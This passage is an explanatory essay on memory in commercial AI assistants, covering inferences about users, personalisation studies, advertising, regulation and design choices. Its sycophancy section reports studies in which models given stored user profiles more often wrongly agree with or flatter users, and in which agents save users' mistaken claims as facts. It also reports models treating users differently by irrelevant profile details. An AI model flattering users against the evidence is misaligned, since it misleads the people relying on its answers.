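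The company could stay much closer to the original terms by using what she said instead of what it inferred about her. The travel assistant could ask, "Will you need to keep medicine cool on this trip?" This question uses her own words for a closely related purpose and doesn't require the company to infer a diagnosis.

General assistants pose a difficulty for the theory because they have few settled norms. A shop assistant and a doctor have distinct roles, but the same chatbot may help someone buy socks and discuss a blood test. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study judged inferences by recipient and purpose, much as the theory predicts, but disagreed about where the boundaries should be.

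### Should the assistant tell her?

The main argument for disclosure is that the woman can't correct or object to an inference she doesn't know about. If she was buying the socks and the cool bag for her father, the assistant may keep tailoring food, travel and exercise advice to an illness she doesn't have. If it showed her "probably has diabetes" next to the three requests the inference was based on, she could correct it in seconds.

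But disclosure could also hurt her. If she had bought the items for herself without suspecting diabetes, reading about it on a shopping website would be frightening. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, an accurate inference about a participant's perseverance under strain brought back memories of a difficult time. Using neutral wording and showing sensitive inferences only on request might reduce this distress, but some people would then never see an important error.

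An incomplete display can falsely reassure people. If the woman deletes everything on her profile page, she may reasonably believe that the assistant no longer treats her as diabetic. It would be more honest to tell her that the page covers only stored notes and inferences, and that older chats can still affect answers. Even a probe of the model's activity would cover only the attributes its designers chose, and the topic of the conversation might affect answers more than any of them.

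Displaying an inference may also create a sensitive record that did not exist before. To show her a probability of diabetes, the company has to calculate one, perhaps for millions of customers who would have received the same answers without it. If the company stores the results, a hacker could steal them, a court could demand them, and anyone who shares her account could read hers. A gender or income panel carries the same risk. Garg's results suggest that it might also display a guess that the probe made from the user's wording but the model never used.

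These objections are stronger against a permanent profile than against disclosure at the moment of use. When the travel assistant suggests a room with a fridge, it could say that the suggestion is based on her earlier request for a medicine bag, and let her reject that reason or limit it to this trip. It would not need to name an illness or store a new inference. The software would have to confirm that the earlier request was in the model's context, since the model's own explanation might not give the real reason for the suggestion. If every suggestion came with such a choice, people would probably soon approve the reasons without reading them, as they do with permission prompts.

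## Memory in commercial AI assistants, its benefits and its risks

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. Users have to explain less, and some answers fit their situation better. But a stored profile can make an assistant more likely to agree with users when they are wrong. ChatGPT and Google Search can also use personal context to choose advertisements.

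### How a memory gets into a reply

A language model keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends, so the software around the model stores text and includes some of it in later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the software writes every stored statement about the user into the model's instructions. The model receives these statements followed by the new question as one piece of text, with no separate channel that marks a memory as background.

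The stored text can be a saved note ("prefers aisle seats"), a passage found by searching past chats, a model's summary of many chats, or material from a linked account such as an email inbox. The companies combine these differently. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's help page on Personal Intelligence, which links Gemini to a person's other Google data.

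| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, uploaded files, linked apps such as Gmail | Past chats, saved instructions, Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Photos, Search and YouTube history | Topics saved during chats, plus search over past chats on paid plans |
| Default | Varies by plan, region and workspace | Links to other Google apps are off until the user opts in | On for individual plans, but off for sensitive topics |
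| To remove a fact | Delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other copy | Delete the chats and disconnect the app | Delete the topic, and the chat if search could find it |
| Chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Temporary chat | Incognito chat |

ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that still affect replies. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete the source. After a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days.

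Claude now saves topics during a chat and lists them in the settings, where the user can edit each one. Deleting a chat does not delete the topics saved from it. In Gemini, a deleted email may continue to affect answers for days.

### One question, with and without memory

Suppose the traveller from the first section asks where to stay in Lisbon for her conference. An assistant without memory gives her decent advice for an average visitor, recommending the old centre for its restaurants and views and mentioning that hotels there fill up early.

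With memory, the software adds four statements to the question. A linked email gives the venue, which is near Oriente station. A saved note lists her budget as €120 a night. In an earlier chat, she mentioned that stairs have been painful since a knee operation. The fourth statement, "is learning French", comes from a chat where she asked for a translation of one French menu.

The assistant now suggests a hotel with a lift near Oriente for €110 and points out that the old centre is steep. Three of the four memories improved the answer. The fourth led it to recommend a French bookshop where she can practise the language, which isn't a hobby of hers.

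Memory can also affect an answer before the model starts writing it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to phrase a web search, so a user's knee problem could determine which hotels it finds, even if the reply never mentions the knee.

### Does personalisation make answers better?

The companies can show that their assistants remember more than they used to. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These gains don't establish that people prefer the resulting answers, since an assistant can recall a detail perfectly and still use it in an annoying way.

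*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, June 2026) tested how well LLMs use what they remember about users to help those users. People judged each stage of this process using 550 conversations from real users.

In the first stage, a model listed lasting traits of each user, and annotators checked them against the conversations. They found problems with 22% more of the traits from real conversations than of those from the invented conversations used in most earlier research. In 53.9% of the doubtful cases, the model had overgeneralised from thin evidence, as in the researchers' "learning French" example. In another 16.1%, it mistook the content of a task for a fact about the person. For example, it credited someone with five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. Some "users" may have been several people, because the researchers grouped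 conversations by internet address.

The second stage was to choose which traits should affect the answer to a new request. Annotators considered about 20% of the traits relevant, while the models selected 40% to 60%. One model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, on the grounds that the answer could "connect to creative processes".

Finally, the models wrote personalised answers using only the traits that people had judged relevant. Annotators rated 54.6% of these answers no better than a generic one. Personalised answers from the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were only slightly better than their generic answers, and two open-weight models did worse with personalisation than without it.

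Zhang and colleagues suggest that mechanical openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning..." can feel robotic or intrusive. Their ratings provide little support for this, since annotators scored answers that mentioned a user's trait almost the same as answers that didn't. But the annotators were reading about strangers, and a person who sees her own knee operation mentioned in a reply about hotels may react more strongly and may also value the advice more. The study can't measure either reaction. Its "no better" results also include ties.

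The early errors seem fairly easy to reduce. When a small classifier flagged doubtful traits and the model revised them, annotators' acceptance rose from 58% to over 90% in a test of 250 traits. Training a small model on people's judgements of relevance raised the share of its choices that people agreed with from 27% to 61%. However, the share of relevant traits it found fell from 94% to 67%, so some useful memories went unused.

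### Memory and sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them despite the evidence. Memory could encourage it because the model receives the user's stored opinions along with the question. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a belief can influence an answer months later without the user restating it.

In October, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues ran the largest controlled test, at Meta (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, and each message contained a claim that deserved some challenge. A model answered each message once. An AI grader, which was given the claim's status, then judged whether the model had wrongly gone along with it. The grader's judgements matched people's about 92% of the time.

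The researchers then changed only the text before the message. The long texts ran to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. The table gives the average change across 14 models.

| Text before the message | Change in wrongful agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| Profile, then long unrelated science and maths text | +2.42 |
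| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long unrelated science and maths text, no profile | −1.45 |

Personal content, not length alone, therefore made these models more agreeable, even when the conversation was someone else's. A mismatched profile on its own changed little. The effect also shrank when other text separated the profile from the message.

All 14 models became more likely to agree wrongly with the user, but by very different amounts. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for the older GPT-4o Mini, so remembering a user evidently doesn't have to make a model flatter them.

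*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects with real people. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 requests each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from forum posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

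Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36% of the time. Adding a memory profile distilled from the student's chats raised these rates by 45 percentage points for Gemini and 33 for Claude, while adding the raw chats raised them by only 12 and 2 points. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either.

The gap between profiles and raw chats probably comes partly from the wording. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Answers were also limited to 75 words, which leaves little room for tactful criticism. Their results complicate the finding about length, because after long conversations with no personal content, Gemini became 9 points more sycophantic and Llama 4 Scout 15 points. The Llama figure is uncertain,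 since the researchers had to discard more than half of those contexts after the model started producing gibberish.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models with stored memories and report a much more alarming number, a median failure rate of 97% for sycophancy. They also found that irrelevant memories affected answers in 53% of cases for the median model, for instance when details of someone's education influenced medical advice. But they deliberately searched for cases that models handle badly. One AI model wrote combinations of memories and questions, another scored how badly three models handled them, and the search kept developing the combinations with the worst results. This gives developers a good collection of hard cases, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user gets a sycophantic answer.

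An agent that updates its own memory could carry a user's mistake into later tasks, for example by accepting a mistaken claim that a supplier always overcharges and saving it as a fact. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents write such claims into lasting profiles and skills.

### Do different people get different quality?

A profile might also change how well an assistant understands a situation. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding designed for people. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is that he will most likely feel joy. The researchers removed questions whose answer might reasonably depend on a person's background, which left 33. They then put a profile of the user in each model's memory. The profile describes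 the user, not the person in the question, so it should not change the answer.

| Model | No profile | Privileged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet any user profile lowered its performance far more than switching from a privileged user's profile to a disadvantaged user's. In Qwen2.5, the gap between privileged and disadvantaged users was reversed. Results by gender, religion and age were also mixed. On requests for emotional advice, Claude 3.7 did significantly worse for women and non-binary people than for men, while a version of Qwen3 did better for them.

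So the models treated users differently for no good reason, but the direction of the bias varied, so a regulator could not apply one correction to every product. All of these models are now old. Training two small models to disregard irrelevant personal details narrowed the gap between groups, though it made both slightly worse at following instructions. In the advice experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, differences between demographic groups were also small compared with the differences between individual conversations.

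### The dispute over personalised persuasion

An assistant that knows what its user cares about might be able to choose the arguments most likely to persuade her. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) is usually cited as evidence that this effect is large. In the study, 900 people held short online debates with another person or with GPT-4, and some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them.

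An 81% rise in the odds of persuasion means a smaller percentage rise in the number of people persuaded. If a human opponent persuades 30 people in 100, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81% gives odds of 0.78, or about 44 people in 100.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. The study's 8,587 participants saw political messages written by GPT-4, either tailored to their characteristics or not. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with almost 77,000 participants, found an average gain from personalisation of under one percentage point. In that study, prompting and further training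 made models much more persuasive, mostly by getting them to supply more factual claims.

The studies disagree mostly because they make different comparisons. The 81% rise in the debate study comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal information to a person without it, so it combines the advantage of being GPT-4 with the advantage of knowing the participant. That study is also much smaller than the other two, and its result is compatible with a rise of anywhere from 26% to 161%. The other two studies isolate personalisation by comparing an AI model with and without the information, and there its effect looks small.

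That conclusion applies to using a few demographic facts and preferences once, on political questions. Knowing someone's age and party probably adds little if the strongest argument is much the same for everyone. A year of chats with an assistant might show that a user is worried about money this month and usually gives in when the assistant praises her judgement. None of the three studies tested that kind of information, so they can't confirm or rule out the fear.

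### Memory and advertising

Two of the companies now let advertisers benefit from personal context. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisements may appear below replies on the Free and Go plans. If the user has personalised advertising and memory switched on, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to choose which ones to show. Advertisers don't receive the chats or memories, and OpenAI doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health or politics. Users can switch off the use of past chats and memory separately. Those on the Free plan can also remove advertisements by accepting fewer messages and features.

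Google changed its privacy policy in October 2026. Sood (2026) reports in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that the company still doesn't use the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos for advertising by default, but may do so if the user connects that content to a service with personalised advertisements. These services include AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, according to Osmundson (2026) in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*. A traveller who connects Gmail so that Search can find restaurants near her hotel may also see advertisements based on the booking. Search may keep what it has already saved even if she later disconnects Gmail.

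Many users would probably object to this second use, judging by how wary of advertisers people were in the study by Monteiro and colleagues.

### The ethical arguments

Someone who switches on an assistant's memory agrees to it without knowing what the assistant will infer. Suppose a man asks over several months about one-bedroom flats, school pick-up rules and closing a joint account. The assistant can guess that he is getting divorced before he has told his family. A friend might guess the same, but friends do not normally keep a searchable record or use it to select advertisements. Nobody could list every possible inference in advance, but people can understand a purpose such as choosing advertisements, so it would be fairer to ask for their consent to each new purpose.

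Manipulation remains a concern despite the small effects in the persuasion experiments, because those experiments measured how well an argument persuaded people, and manipulation can also work through timing. A loan advertisement is more tempting in the week when someone has asked how to pay the rent. OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems and do not influence ChatGPT's replies. If so, users don't have to suspect that each recommendation is paid for, but a well-timed advertisement can still exploit a worry that memory has revealed.

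Dependence is harder to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI promotes dependence and makes people less inclined to act generously towards others. If memory increases sycophancy, it could plausibly increase dependence too. But people already rely on diaries and family doctors to remember things, and few people think this is bad in itself. Dependence becomes a problem if an agreeable assistant replaces a friend who would have told the user they were wrong.

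One defence of unequal treatment is that identical answers can be unfair. A single parent with two jobs and an executive with a housekeeper need different advice about stress. This defence works when the user's circumstances bear on the question, but it doesn't excuse the results on Kevin's promotion, where those circumstances were irrelevant.

Memory can also make it harder to switch assistants. On OpenAI's forum, in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user said saved memories were a big part of why they chose ChatGPT over Claude, and called the move to generated summaries "really disruptive". Users who switch after years of correcting one assistant face months of misunderstandings with the next. Anthropic lets users import memories from other assistants and export their own, but calls the feature experimental. A list of facts is also easier to move than what a service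 infers from thousands of chats.

Despite these risks, users have an interest in an assistant that remembers them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a person with a gluten allergy who wants recipes without mentioning the allergy every week. The interest is stronger for someone with a disability or a bereavement, for whom repeating the facts is painful as well as tedious. Critics can accept this and still object to automatic inference, because users could get the same benefit from notes they write themselves. But people don't always know which facts will be useful, and the traveller would probably not have thought to save a note about stairs.

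### Which rules apply

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers stored memories and inferences about identifiable people. A company needs a legal basis for using them, and may not freely reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation has extra protection, and a consumer service will usually need explicit consent to use it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveals such facts indirectly, which could include the man's questions about flats if they disclosed his sexual orientation. Users can ask to see, correct and delete their data, and a company must stop using it for direct marketing if they object. They can also take the data they provided to another service, but regulators do not interpret this right as covering what the company inferred.

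OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

The AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty with the same effects. These bans have applied since February 2025, and the delay to Article 14 did not affect them. Because the harm must be significant, an assistant that is slightly too flattering is probably legal.

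In the United States, users' privacy rights depend largely on the state they live in. California's consumer privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information. It lets residents see, correct and delete what large companies hold about them, and limit some uses of sensitive data. Nationally, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which can include breaking public promises about memory. American health-privacy law mostly binds healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. OpenAI tells healthcare customers that its agreement under that law does not cover its newer memory, and that they should not enter patients' information when using it.

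### Comparing the practical designs

Limiting memory to a project is the most direct protection against irrelevant details. If the traveller keeps her work and her medical questions in separate projects, details about her knee cannot appear in a report for her manager. ChatGPT's project-only memory lets nothing pass between a project and other chats. In Claude, information from a project can reach chats outside it unless the user turns off "Use account memory". Separation also blocks useful connections, so the traveller would have to mention her knee again when searching for a hotel.

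Temporary chats suit a single sensitive question, but users can easily misunderstand how they work. A temporary chat in ChatGPT adds nothing to memory, but it can use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized". In Claude, users can turn memory off for one chat, but the chat stays in their history, where later searches can find it. An incognito chat stays out of the history, though Anthropic still retains it for 30 days, according to its *Use incognito chats*. In Gemini, a chat can still be used to personalise later ones even if the user turns off Personal Intelligence for it. ChatGPT and Claude also don't let users change their choice once a conversation has started, and people often don't know at the start that a question about sleep will turn into one about their marriage.

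If the assistant shows a notice when it uses a memory, she can catch mistakes such as the French lessons. ChatGPT can list its sources below a reply and link to the chat or email it used, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not include everything that affected the answer. Google's "Try without personalization" button regenerates the reply, so she can see what her data changed, which a list of sources doesn't show. But answers also vary by chance, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

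Expiry is the least developed of these designs in consumer products. Some organisations that use Claude can have it delete memories that nobody has updated within a set period. A single period would be crude because facts stay relevant for different lengths of time. A hotel budget is out of date after the trip, a knee injury may take a year to heal, and an allergy can last for life. Forgetting the allergy could be dangerous. An assistant could give each fact a review date when saving it, then ask the user after that date whether the fact is still true.

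By default, Claude's memory stores nothing about health, religion, politics and similar subjects. The first time Claude declines to save such a fact, it shows a notice that lets the user switch this kind of memory on. If she does, Claude notifies her each time it saves one. It never stores immigration status or criminal history, even at her request. The default applies only to memory, so on a paid plan a search of past chats could still find the conversation about her knee.

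She would have more control if the assistant asked permission when it used a memory rather than when it saved one. Before searching for hotels, it could ask, "Should I take your knee into account?" She could say yes for the hotel search and no for an insurance quote. To avoid approval fatigue, the assistant would have to ask only about sensitive facts that would change the answer. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested were poor at picking out those facts without extra training.
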